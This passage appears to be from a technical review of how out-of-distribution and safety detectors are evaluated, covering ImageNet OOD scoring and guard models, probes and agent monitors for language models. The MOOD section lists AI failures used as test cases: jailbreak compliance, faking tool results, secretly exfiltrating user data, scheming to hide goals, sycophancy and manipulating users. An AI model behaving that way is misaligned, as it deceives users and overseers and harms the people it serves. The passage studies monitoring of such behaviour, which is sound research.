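To measure what fitting adds, Lee and Kang needed a good score that uses no OOD data. They start from the Mahalanobis score, scale each image's features to length 1, and whiten them, which makes the features uncorrelated and gives them equal variance within classes. If z(x) are the whitened features and μ_c is the mean of class c, the squared distance to that class is

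d_c(x) = ‖z(x) − μ_c‖²

An ImageNet input has 1,000 such distances, one per class. The reference score, called VarRatio, compares the smallest distance with the variance of all of them:

S(x) = log min_c d_c(x) − log Var_c(d_c(x))

A higher score suggests more strongly that an image is out-of-distribution. With three classes, an image at distances 1, 9 and 11 scores −2.9 because it is close to one class and far from the others. An image at distances 6, 7 and 8 scores 2.2 because it is not close to any class.

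VarRatio is a demanding baseline: it had a higher average AUROC than the Mahalanobis score on length-1 features for 16 of the 17 networks.

### What fitting gains and what it keeps

The table gives average AUROCs. "Reported" is the within protocol, and "kept" is the hold-out protocol. The 13 channels are summary numbers such as the distance to the nearest class, the energy, and the gap between the two largest logits. The linear detectors use a ridge penalty.

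| Detector | Fitted parameters (ImageNet) | ImageNet, reported | ImageNet, kept | CIFAR-100, reported | CIFAR-100, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarRatio | 0 | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| 13 channels, linear | 13 | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| 13 channels, small network | 140,000 | 93.37 | 89.84 | 87.62 | 79.77 |
| Whitened features, linear | about 1,000 | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |
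| Whitened features, network | 660,000 | 99.08 | 91.41 | 94.21 | 74.54 |

On ImageNet, the linear fit on the whitened features appears to beat VarRatio by 9.78 points, but the gain falls to 2.52 points on unseen datasets. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.67 points becomes a loss of 6.14 points on unseen datasets, so it would have been better not to fit anything.

The difference is larger at a fixed threshold. The same linear detector's reported FPR95 is 4.98% on ImageNet and 35.32% on unseen datasets. On CIFAR-100, the figures are 26.20% and 79.84%, compared with 72.72% for VarRatio.

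The 13-channel rows are a direct test of detector size because the input stays the same. Going from 13 parameters to 140,000 raises the reported ImageNet score by 1.28 points and lowers the kept score by 0.31. Lee and Kang also tried seven other network sizes, up to 540,000 parameters. The kept score stayed between 89.81 and 90.08, slightly below the linear fit's 90.15. These differences are too small to show that extra parameters do harm, but they give no sign of a benefit. A researcher who used only the within protocol would have concluded that a larger detector is better.

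The choice of protocol can reverse a ranking. On CIFAR-100, the linear fit on the whitened features scores almost 7 points higher than the 13-channel network under the within protocol, but 5 points lower under the hold-out protocol.

Tuning a single constant is much safer. One detector subtracts a multiple of the distances' variance from the smallest distance, and the multiple is its only adjustable number. When Lee and Kang chose it on the benchmark's designated validation dataset, the average inflation was −0.02 points on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. When they chose it separately on each tested dataset, the inflation was 0.52 points on ImageNet and 1.53 on CIFAR-100. The validation dataset is also one of the test datasets, so even choosing the multiple there is not a complete hold-out test.

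### Sorted and unsorted class distances

If extra parameters don't explain the inflation, the detector's input might. Lee and Kang suspected that the inflation depends on whether the input shows which class an image is near. To test this, they fitted one linear detector on the class distances in class order and another on the same distances sorted by size.

Suppose one image has distances of 2, 9 and 7 from cats, dogs and trucks, and another has distances of 9, 2 and 7. The first image is nearest to cats and the second to dogs, but after sorting, both lists are 2, 7, 9 and no longer show which class each distance belongs to. Like a disabled-structure control, sorting removes only this information and keeps every parameter. On ImageNet, the detectors with and without sorting both take 1,001 numbers: the 1,000 distances and the squared length of z.

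| Class distances | ImageNet, reported | ImageNet, kept | CIFAR-100, reported | CIFAR-100, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted | 92.05 | 88.94 | 86.85 | 80.02 |
| Unsorted | 98.44 | 90.11 | 92.95 | 76.12 |

On ImageNet, the inflation is 3.11 points with sorted distances and 8.33 with unsorted ones. On CIFAR-100, it is 6.83 and 16.83. It is larger with unsorted distances for all 17 networks. Both detectors have the same number of parameters, so parameter count cannot explain the difference. Sorting removes the information about which class each distance belongs to, so the control isolates the effect of that information.

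More inflation doesn't always mean a worse detector. On ImageNet, the unsorted distances still kept 1.17 points more than the sorted ones, but this advantage reversed in two of the four ways that Lee and Kang ran the analysis. On CIFAR-100, the sorted distances kept more in all four.

### Random directions with 13 parameters

The other matched control compares the 13 channels with 13 random directions. Each direction is a randomly weighted sum of the whitened features, so it can respond to a particular class, whereas the channels stay the same when the classes are reordered. The linear detector fitted on either set has 13 inputs and 13 fitted parameters.

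| Input | ImageNet, reported | ImageNet, kept | CIFAR-100, reported | CIFAR-100, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 channels | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| 13 random directions | 69.35 | 58.44 | 75.11 | 54.70 |

The random directions inflate the score by 10.92 points on ImageNet and 20.41 on CIFAR-100, compared with 1.94 and 4.80 for the channels. These differences are far larger than the 1.61-point rise in inflation when the 13-channel detector grew from 13 to 540,000 parameters. At these sizes, the kind of information in the input matters more than the number of parameters.

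This control is less clean than sorting, because the channels are also hand-designed for detection and some of them use logits. The random directions also make very poor detectors, and poor detectors might simply have larger gaps. Lee and Kang answer this objection by comparing detectors of equal quality. On CIFAR-100, a fit on four weighted sums of the sorted distances had almost the same AUROC as the fit on all the unsorted distances, but its inflation was 4.14 points, compared with 16.83 for the unsorted fit.

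The paper's claim that the size of the fit doesn't change what it keeps is true only when the input is fixed. Each additional random direction adds one parameter but also some new information about the image. Using all the directions (1,024 in a typical network) instead of 13 raised the kept ImageNet score from 58.44 to 91.65. A size control for a fitted detector should therefore change the parameter count without changing the input, as the 13-channel networks do.

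### The inflation as a length and an angle

For a linear detector, the inflation has a simple formula. Let Δ_t be the vector from the average ID input to the average input of OOD dataset t, in units of the spread within each group. The best linear detector for t scores inputs by their position along Δ_t and separates the two averages by d' = ‖Δ_t‖ standard deviations.

A detector fitted on the other OOD datasets scores inputs along the average displacement of those datasets instead. If that direction makes an angle θ_t with Δ_t, the separation on t is only ‖Δ_t‖ cos θ_t. The difference is

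d'_within − d'_hold-out = ‖Δ_t‖ · (1 − cos θ_t)

The loss is therefore large when an OOD dataset lies far from the ID data in a direction that the other OOD datasets don't share. Lee and Kang convert a separation d' to AUROC using AUROC = Φ(d'/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, a separation of 2 gives an AUROC of 92.1. If cos θ_t is 0.9, the hold-out separation is 1.8 and the AUROC falls to 89.8. If cos θ_t is 0.5, the separation is 1 and the AUROC falls to 76.0.

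The formula also explains the effect of sorting. If one OOD dataset lies near cats and another near trucks, they change different entries in the unsorted list, so their displacements point in different directions. In the sorted list, both change the smallest entry, so the displacements are nearly parallel. The average cosine between displacements was 0.910 for inputs that hide the class and 0.418 for inputs that show it.

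At 13 parameters, the channels have an average displacement of 1.61 and a cosine of 0.891, which gives a predicted loss of about 0.18, and the measured loss was 0.17. The random directions have a displacement of only 0.55 but a cosine of 0.403, which gives a predicted loss of 0.33, and the measured loss was 0.41. Over 274 combinations of classifier and input, the rank correlation between predicted and measured loss was 0.973.

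The formula assumes that ID and OOD inputs have the same covariance, and it applies only by analogy to a detector with hidden layers. In some settings, the measured loss was as low as three quarters or as high as five thirds of the predicted loss. Computing the angle also requires samples from several OOD datasets. A researcher who has those can usually run the hold-out test, so the formula is more useful as an explanation than as a replacement for the test.

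### What identifies a dataset

Li and colleagues found the same lack of transfer with a different method. They kept only the feature directions that best separated ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. The Mahalanobis score then improved on ImageNet-OOD but got worse on textures and iNaturalist. In another experiment, they trained a classifier of keyboards and porcupines with an extra OOD class of cups and skyscrapers. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice.

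Even very small networks can recognise a dataset. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained networks to identify which of three large web collections an image came from. Guessing gives 33.3% accuracy, and 20 machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%. A standard network reached 84.7%, and one with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. A linear layer reached 76.2% on frozen features from a network that had never trained on these collections. Unsurprisingly, then, a linear detector with about 1,000 parameters can exploit dataset identity.

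Liu and He added noise, blur and colour changes to the images, and accuracy stayed high, so they concluded that the networks were using more than low-level traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) dispute this in *What Are We Really Measuring?*. The collections differ in original image size, and resizing every image to a common format leaves traces. Three trained networks assigned 75% to 83% of computer-generated textures of 100 × 100 pixels to a collection in which that size is common. Shrinking all photographs to 112 pixels before enlarging them to 224 cut accuracy from about 85% to about 70%. That step also removes real detail, so the whole drop can't be attributed to resizing traces.

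The "dataset identity" in Lee and Kang's results may likewise mix content with image processing, which their experiments don't separate. A detector that recognises digits could be useful wherever digits appear unexpectedly, but one that recognises traces of resizing would have little value outside the benchmark.

### How far the result reaches

These results concern post-hoc detectors fitted on OOD samples. They don't imply that an ensemble or an added head trained and tuned without OOD data has a similarly inflated score. Lee and Kang also tested only linear detectors on image classifiers with one type of network, so another fitting method might keep more of its gain.

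The small number of OOD datasets is another limitation. With unsorted distances on ImageNet, the inflation was 13.65 points when the hold-out fit used one other dataset and 8.33 points when it used four. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 25.93 points with one dataset to 16.83 with five. In both cases the inflation was still falling at the largest number of datasets available, so a detector fitted on dozens of varied sources might keep much more of its reported score.

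Which input works better can also depend on the number of OOD datasets used for fitting. On ImageNet, sorted distances scored higher than unsorted ones with one fitting dataset (88.27 compared with 84.80), but unsorted distances scored higher with four. Anyone who reports a hold-out result should therefore say how many OOD datasets the fit used.

The hold-out protocol is the right test for a detector that must handle unknown sources. If a factory camera needs to catch one known fault and the engineers have examples of it, the within protocol is closer to the real task.

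### Malicious prompts from unseen datasets

Detectors of malicious prompts for language models show a similar gap. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) fitted linear probes to the activations of frozen language models, using 18 public datasets. Some contain harmful requests or instructions hidden in emails, and others contain ordinary prompts. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 99.6 when the training data included other prompts from the tested datasets and 91.2 when each tested dataset was excluded from training. The gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four models.

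A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset with 89.1% accuracy from the same activations. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so in those datasets a detector could use the source as a shortcut to the label. This shortcut can't fully explain the drop in accuracy on new datasets, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that mix malicious and benign prompts.

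Fomin also tried a larger probe with 512 hidden units and about 2.1 million weights, compared with 4,096 for the linear probe. On unseen datasets, the larger probe's AUROC was 84.1 and the linear probe's was 91.2. However, the larger probe was more accurate on 11 of the 17 test sets (two of the original 18 were merged). The AUROC pools scores from separately fitted probes, and these scores may not share a scale, so it may exaggerate how much the larger size hurts performance.

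Fomin removed the information that identifies datasets by deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best predicted the source, but average accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points. Deleting 16 random directions, as a matched control, changed it by 0.02 points. The effect of the targeted deletion ranged from a gain of 21.4 points on one attack dataset to a loss of 34.4 on another, which suggests that some of the same directions also help to recognise attacks.

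## Safety monitors for language models

A guard model is a classifier that reads a language model's conversation and labels it safe or unsafe. Larger guard models tend to catch more unsafe conversations, so anyone who adds a detection structure to a guard model should show that the structure helps more than enlarging the model would.

Of the four recent papers in this section, only *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) is about detecting OOD inputs. The other three concern safety more broadly. *UpSafe°C* makes a model's own answers safer, *StepSafe* stops AI agents before they take a harmful action, and *Latent Safety Probes* examines whether a classifier on a model's activations can predict unsafe answers.

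### A benchmark built from withheld failures

Public guard models have trained on large collections of known failures, so it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. Feng and colleagues instead trained their own guard models on a narrow dataset and held out several known kinds of failure for testing. They call the resulting benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

The training set has 85,164 conversations, with prompts from a public collection of requests to AI assistants. One language model wrote answers with a chosen level of harmful intent, and another scored how harmful each answer was. These scores determined the safe and unsafe labels. Each guard model is a pretrained language model with a classifier head, fine-tuned on these labels.

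The table gives recall, the share of unsafe conversations flagged, for a guard model built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The threshold flags 1% of safe conversations of the familiar kind.

| Test set | What the assistant does | Guard model alone (%) | With two OOD detectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 46.3 | 70.0 |
| Missing tools | Pretends that a failed or nonexistent function worked | 0.6 | 0.7 |
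| Hidden tool calls | Secretly uses a tool, for example to email the user's data | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | Writes code with a security hole | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | Plans in its reasoning to hide a harmful goal | 37.1 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 49.9 | 59.9 |
| Controlling | Steers the user towards harmful actions | 82.7 | 89.7 |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | Fails in ways covered by the training set | 90.8 | 91.1 |

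The base models' pretraining data may have included text about all these failures. Feng and colleagues argue that models learn most safety behaviour in later training, so leaving the failures out of that stage is a realistic test. They also had a language model search a sample of the guard models' training conversations for each withheld failure. It found matches for "controlling" in 7.8% of the conversations, and for each of the other six in at most 2.9%. They attribute most matches to errors by the searching model, but the guard model also does best on "controlling", so that failure may be the most familiar of the seven.

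### Four detectors and a weighted sum

Feng and colleagues tested four kinds of OOD detector:

- The ensemble detector runs five guard models and takes the highest of their scores.
- The perplexity detector is a second language model, fine-tuned on the safe training conversations. Its score is higher when it predicts the text of a new conversation badly.
- The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the guard model's final-layer activations lie from their average on safe training conversations.
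- The instruction-tuned detector is a model trained to follow general instructions. It rates how well a conversation follows a written set of rules, or how certain it is of that judgement.

They combine a guard model and a detector by adding their scores:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_OOD(x)

The scores need a weight λ because they have different scales. Mahalanobis distances typically run from 50 to 100, while the guard model's logits are much smaller. If λ is 0.1, a conversation with a guard score of −3 and a distance of 90 gets a total of 6, and one with a guard score of −1 and a distance of 55 gets 4.5. The more unfamiliar conversation ranks as more suspicious, although the guard model scored it as safer.

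For each combination, they chose the largest λ that did not lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations. They used no OOD data to choose λ, so this method avoids the inflation that Lee and Kang measured in detectors fitted on OOD samples.

With Gemma 2 9B, the Mahalanobis detector raised average recall from 38.8% to 44.8%, the perplexity detector raised it to 43.1%, and the two together raised it to 45.7%. However, an appendix lists 44.8% for the combined setting, and the abstract reports a rise from 39% to 45%. These averages include the familiar unsafe conversations. On the seven withheld failures alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%.

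The perplexity and Mahalanobis detectors help with different failures. Flattery makes many words in an answer surprising, which raises the perplexity score. A false claim that a function worked takes only a few words, so it barely changes a score averaged over a long conversation. The Mahalanobis detector helps most when a failure's activations lie far from the line along which familiar safe and unsafe conversations vary. Even with both detectors in use, recall stayed below 3% on the function-calling and code failures.

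### The guard model with 20 times more parameters

Feng and colleagues claim that adding OOD detection increases recall more than using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters. Their evidence comes from the Qwen2.5 family of language models, where the smallest guard model had an average recall of 29.3%. Adding both detectors raised recall by 7.4 points, while replacing the model with the largest guard model raised it by 6.7.

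| | Small guard model with both detectors | Large guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion, plus 1.5 billion in the perplexity model | 32 billion |
| Operations per word fragment | about 6 billion | about 64 billion |
| Training data | 85,164 labelled conversations, with the safe ones used again for the detectors | 85,164 labelled conversations |
| False-positive rate, familiar conversations | 1% | 1% |
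| Average recall | 36.7% | 36.0% |

The paper does not report the computation needed to run the models, so the figures here are estimates that assume two operations per parameter. The large guard model has about 11 times as many parameters as the small combination, and so needs about 11 times as much computation. The factor of 20 compares only the guard models. It could still be roughly right for storage, because a system could store the weights shared by the two small models once. Both were fine-tuned from the same pretrained network with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

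Both arms have the same labelled data and the same false-positive rate on familiar conversations, and all the models come from one family. These controls strengthen the comparison, but the lead of 0.7 points is small. The error bars come from bootstrap resampling, so they leave out variation between training runs.

The results for separate test sets also weaken the claim. The table leaves out the function-calling and code failures, where all three arms had recall below 1%.

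| Test set | Small guard model (%) | Small with both detectors (%) | Large guard model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12.4 | 35.9 | 32.0 |
| Scheming | 35.8 | 43.3 | 24.8 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 40.6 | 54.8 | 55.7 |
| Controlling | 60.8 | 74.2 | 86.3 |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 83.9 | 84.2 | 88.6 |

The small guard model combined with OOD detection leads the large guard model overall only because of the scheming test set. Without that test set, the combination would average 35.7% and the large model 37.6%. On scheming, the small guard model alone already beat the large one by 11 points, so OOD detection explains less than half of the combination's 18.5-point lead there.

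The claim also fails for Gemma 2. These are the average recalls for both families, again including familiar unsafe conversations.

| Base model | Guard model alone (%) | With Mahalanobis (%) | With both detectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3 | 34.1 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0 | 38.4 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0 | 43.6 | 43.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5 | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
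| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4 | 43.0 | 40.8 |

With both detectors, the 2B model reached 34.8%, below the 9B guard model's 38.8% and the 27B guard model's 40.4%. Interpolating between the guard models suggests that a guard model would need about 4.7 billion parameters to match the combination, whose two language models have about 4 billion in total. For this family, using both detectors did little better than using a larger guard model.

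The large guard models may also be poorly tuned. Feng and colleagues used the same learning rate, batch size and LoRA settings at every size, and they suggest this is why the combined monitors got worse between 9B and 27B. A well-tuned 32B guard model might therefore outperform the small combination.

### What the Mahalanobis detector adds

The paper's best evidence, which does not depend on the factor of 20, comes from the Mahalanobis detector. This detector reuses activations that the guard model has already computed and stores only their mean and covariance, so the guard model alone is almost exactly its parameter-matched baseline. The detector improved average recall for all six base models, by 2.6 to 7.6 points, and extra size cannot explain the improvement.

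Smaller models with this detector also beat larger guard models in some cases. The 7B Qwen2.5 model with the detector reached 38.4%, compared with 36.0% for the 32B guard model alone. The 9B Gemma model with the detector reached 44.8%, compared with 40.4% for the 27B guard model. These leads are wider than the one in the headline comparison, and no second language model adds to the parameter count, but the doubts about tuning still apply.

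One reservation is that Feng and colleagues chose the detector's design by comparing six versions on the withheld failures. These versions used activations from either the pretrained model or the guard model and summarised them in three ways. The version they used throughout takes the guard model's activations at the last token. With Gemma 2 9B, it gained 6.0 points, while the other five gained at most 1.8. There is a good reason to prefer this version, because the guard model's classifier reads the same activations, but choosing it on a separate set of failures would have given a fairer estimate.

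The perplexity detector needs a different control because it adds a second language model. One option is to double the guard model's parameters, and another is to replace the perplexity model with a second guard model. A disabled-structure control could keep the perplexity model but fine-tune it on unrelated conversations. If its score still helped as much, the benefit would not come from fine-tuning on the guard model's training data.

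More varied training data helped more than either detector. Feng and colleagues trained additional guard models on the original data plus six of the seven withheld sets, then tested each model on the remaining set. With Gemma 2 9B, average recall across the seven sets was 51.8%, compared with 31.3% for the original guard model and 39.2% with both detectors. Recall on scheming rose from 37.1% to 81.6%.

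Part of this gain comes from similarities between the test sets, two of which involve deception about function calls. To account for this, the paper also uses six guard models, each trained with only one extra set, and counts a conversation as caught if any of them flags it. That method averaged 47.0%. Combining the data in one model clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool calls but did little or nothing for most of the other failures.

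### False alarms on unfamiliar but safe conversations

The 1% false-positive rate applies only to familiar conversations. OOD detectors can also flag safe conversations because the conversations are unusual, so Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. With Gemma 2 9B, the guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding the perplexity detector raised the share flagged to 10.9%, adding the Mahalanobis detector instead raised it to 98.4%, and adding both raised it to 97.8%.

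These false alarms can remove most of the advantage. Suppose 1% of a service's safe conversations are as unfamiliar as the Swahili ones. The monitor with both detectors would flag nearly all of those and 1% of the rest, for a false-positive rate of about 2%. At a 2% false-positive rate on familiar conversations, a guard model alone had an average recall of 44.1%, so the gain would shrink from about 7 points to less than 2.

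Developers can reduce false alarms on a new kind of harmless conversation once they know about them. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis detector cut its false alarm rate on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. But each new kind of harmless conversation may need the same treatment, and someone has to review the flagged examples first. A larger guard model uses more computation but may require less of this work.

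The gain also depends on how many false alarms a service can accept. At a 0.5% false-alarm rate, using both detectors raised recall by only 1.8 points, from 33.7% to 35.5%. That threshold depends on about 11 of the 2,160 familiar safe test conversations, so it is less certain.

### Ensembles of guard models and reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training. As the language model changes, its answers can become unlike those the reward model learned from, and training may then favour answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Coste and colleagues (2024) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) applied ensembles to reward models, and Feng and colleagues cite that work as the precedent for their ensemble of guard models.

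The parameter-matched control for an ensemble of reward models is a single, larger reward model. The guard models allow a rough version of this comparison, and the table gives their average recall.

| Base model family | One guard model | Five guard models | One larger guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 32.0% (7B) | 33.5% (five of 7B) | 36.0% (32B) |
| Gemma 2 | 38.8% (9B) | 37.1% (five of 9B) | 40.4% (27B) |

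The Qwen2.5 comparison is nearly matched in computation, since five 7B models need about as much as one 35B model. The single 32B model did better than the ensemble by 2.5 points. For Gemma 2, the single larger model also did better, with about 60% of the ensemble's computation. Feng and colleagues found that the five models' scores were highly correlated. All five start from the same pretrained network, which probably limits how much they can disagree.

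This result may not carry over to reward models. The guard ensemble raises an alarm if any member gives a high score, whereas a cautious reward ensemble would use the lowest score, so an answer would count as good only if every member rated it highly. Training also pushes the language model towards answers that a reward model overrates, and a fixed set of test conversations does not reproduce that pressure. A direct test would train the language model against each kind of reward model and have independent judges rate its answers.

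### Safety experts with 1.59 billion parameters

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *UpSafe°C*, add parameters to the language model instead of monitoring it from outside. They train a small linear classifier on each layer's activations and pick the three layers whose classifiers best separate harmful from harmless requests. In each of these layers, they make three copies of the feed-forward block, which processes each word fragment separately. The copies become "safety experts", and a small router chooses two of the four blocks for each word fragment.

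The experts and routers first train on 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers. The experts then stay fixed while the routers train on the same requests and 915 harmless ones to learn when to use the original block. The new experts add 1.59 billion parameters to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising the total from 8.03 to 9.62 billion, of which 8.56 billion are active for any one token.

Sun and colleagues compared four versions of the model. The safety rate is the share of answers that a judging model did not place in its most harmful category, averaged over four test sets.

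| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Total parameters | Trained parameters | Safety rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.03 billion | none | 80.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA | about 8.05 billion | 21 million | 84.3 |
| Safety experts, one training stage | 9.62 billion | 1.59 billion | 86.8 |
| Safety experts, two training stages | 9.62 billion | 1.59 billion | 92.6 |

The version with one training stage has the same size and layout as the full method, but its experts and routers train together on all 1,915 requests, without a separate stage for specialisation. It works like a disabled-structure control. Because the two versions are the same size, size does not explain the last 5.8 points of the full method's gain. The full method also beat this control for the other five base models, by 1.8 to 6.2 points.

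The extra parameters did little by themselves. The one-stage version beat ordinary fine-tuning on three of the six base models and lost on the other three, and its average safety rate was 0.2 points lower. This is evidence against a simple effect of size, although training so many new parameters on fewer than 2,000 examples may also have caused overfitting.

The position of the experts also mattered. With the same number of added parameters, experts in the chosen layers gave a safety rate of 90.8% on jailbreak prompts, compared with 76.0% and 88.4% for two other sets of three layers taken from earlier studies of where models process safety.

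Sun and colleagues showed that the two-stage training improves a model with added experts. They did not test an ordinary dense model with 9.62 billion parameters, so their results can't establish whether experts use 1.59 billion parameters better than a larger dense model would. A dense control would have wider feed-forward blocks in the same three layers, trained on the same data.

None of these tests measures OOD detection. The paper describes some of its prompts as out-of-distribution, but the tests measure how safely the model answers, not whether it recognises a prompt as unfamiliar. The paper's router distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and an unfamiliar request can be either.

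### Training a 4B monitor or doubling its size

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *STEPSAFE*, train a monitor for AI agents that use tools. Before each action, the monitor decides whether the agent should continue, ask for clarification or stop. They summarise performance with Youden's J:

J = share of unsafe tasks flagged + share of safe tasks never flagged − 1

The paper multiplies J by 100, so a monitor that flags 73% of unsafe tasks and 20% of safe ones has a J of 53, and one that flags every task has a J of 0.

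Training begins with supervised fine-tuning on 2,402 labelled steps, each with a short explanation and a verdict. Reinforcement learning then rewards the monitor for acting at the right time. A further training signal comes from the detailed labels and from rules that the monitor derives from its own false alarms. The base models are Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Training | J at 4B | J at 8B |
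|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 35.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 46.2 | not reported |
| Full method | 53.0 | 54.4 |

Gu and colleagues point out that their full method raised J by 24.5 points at 4B, while doubling the size of the untrained model raised it by only 7.4. Training a small monitor for the task therefore works better than using an untrained one twice the size. But ordinary fine-tuning accounted for 17.7 of the 24.5 points, and the new parts of the method added the other 6.8.

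An 8B model with only supervised fine-tuning would be a better control. It would be trained on the same labelled steps, so comparing it with the full 4B method would test the new training techniques against extra size. The untrained 8B model had neither the labels nor the new techniques, so its low score could be due to the lack of either or both.

The missing 8B result for fine-tuning alone could change the conclusion. If fine-tuning also added 17.7 points at 8B, the fine-tuned model would reach a J of 53.6, slightly above the full method at 4B, and the new techniques would add only 0.8 points. This is only an illustration, since the larger model starts from a higher score and could well gain less from fine-tuning.

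In the completed rows, the gain from size also depended on training. Doubling the model's size added 7.4 points without training but only 1.4 with the full method. The full 4B method had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across three training runs, so the 1.4-point gain could easily be noise.

Gu and colleagues controlled for the amount of labelled data. Reinforcement learning used about 22,000 labelled steps, far more than the initial fine-tuning, so they also tried supervised fine-tuning on the larger set. Three versions of this gave J values of 44.6, 40.1 and 24.5, all below the 46.2 from fine-tuning on the smaller set. The extra labels alone do not explain the method's advantage at 4B.

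### Response length as a rival to a probe

A detector can match its baseline's parameter count and still look good for a reason unrelated to its design. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied whether a probe that recognises harmful requests from a language model's activations can also predict unsafe answers. The two tasks differ because a model may recognise a harmful request and refuse it.

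In one of Li and colleagues' scenarios, the prompt gives the language model a persona. The probe's score is the predicted probability that the request is harmful minus the predicted probability that the model will refuse. Averaged over 12 tests, probes beat the comparison method by 20.4 AUROC points. They then fitted a logistic regression using only the length of the response.

| Language model | Probe, AUROC | Response length, AUROC |
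|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.3 | 65.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 66.5 | 64.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 54.8 | 71.0 |

A baseline that used only response length, with one weight and a constant, beat the probe for three of the four models. A parameter-matched baseline would miss this problem. If the activations contain clues to the length of the response, two probes of equal size can both use them, and we could learn nothing about safety from their equal scores. The table shows that a high score in this scenario is weak evidence of anything more sophisticated than using length, though it does not prove that the probes relied on length.

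The choice of comparison method mattered even more in another scenario, which varied whether a request appeared to be part of an evaluation. Probes beat a list of 16 text patterns by 38.5 points at spotting refusals. Compared with the best guard model for each task, they were only 1.8 points ahead at recognising harmful requests and 1.0 point behind at predicting unsafe behaviour. Li and colleagues chose both the probes and the guard models after seeing the results, so these small gaps are exploratory.

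The evaluation prompts in that scenario also contained item numbers that correlated with the labels, and some requests appeared in both the training and test data. Li and colleagues fixed the numbering, kept repeated requests in the same split and trained new probes to predict unsafe answers directly. On Llama, these probes reached an AUROC of 98.3. They still reached 97.3 when every test request was harmful, so recognising harmful requests could not explain the result. Holding the harmfulness of requests constant was a much better check than changing the size of the probe.

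The same kind of check would help with OOD detectors for conversations. Feng and colleagues found that their test conversations overlapped considerably with the training set in length and reading level. But overlapping distributions can still differ enough to raise a detector's score, so it would be worth reporting the recall of a length-only detector at the same 1% false-positive rate.
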